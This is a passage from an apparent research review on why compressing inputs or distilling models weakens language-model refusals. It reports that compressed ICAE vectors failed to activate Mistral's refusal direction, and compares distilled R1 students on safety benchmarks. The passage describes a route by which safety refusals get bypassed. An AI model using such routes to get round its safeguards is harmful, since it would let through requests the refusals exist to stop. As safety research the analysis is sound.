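The encoders had learned to preserve the meaning of a text, and in published examples the models' outputs clearly reflected what the user wanted. But the encoders' training did not require the vectors to trigger a refusal. With ICAE, harmful requests that normally activated the refusal direction stopped activating it at almost every layer. When Nguyen and Lin added a correction to the compressed vectors, Mistral's refusal rate on HarmBench returned to its original 57.5%, which shows that the model could still refuse but the uncorrected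 vectors were failing to activate that ability.

This resembles the failure of assistants that received vectors from an unfamiliar layer of their image encoder. Nguyen and Lin's test was deliberately more severe than typical use, since existing systems usually compress a long document and leave the user's question as text. An encoder with limited space might well replace an obscure name with something more general, but the test provides little evidence of this because the published results are averages over many kinds of request.

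### Missing coverage, smaller capacity or fewer layers?

The models distilled from R1 come closest to separating these three explanations. The two smallest learned from the same examples and have 28 layers each, but the larger of the two gave nearly twice as many safe responses on StrongREJECT, so neither coverage nor depth can explain the difference. Capacity might explain it, but the two models also differed in what they had learned before distillation, and they were almost equally safe on WildJailbreak. No experiment here varied the number of layers while keeping the number of weights and the training data fixed, and none removed one harm from the sample to see whether the distilled model still refused it.

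The late-layer version of the hypothesis requires that losing layers weakens refusals of rare harms more than refusals of common ones. The distillation results do not support this, because refusals weakened in students that had kept every layer. In the rare-knowledge version, refusals could weaken either because the training sample lacks examples of rare harms or because the student lacks the capacity to store facts about them. Missing examples are a fault in the data rather than an effect of compression, and could weaken refusals even in a student as large as its teacher. Limited capacity fits the hypothesis better, since small models store far fewer facts. Adding refusals to the sample might fill the gap in the data, but a student too small to store what obscure substances do would still have to learn each dangerous name separately.
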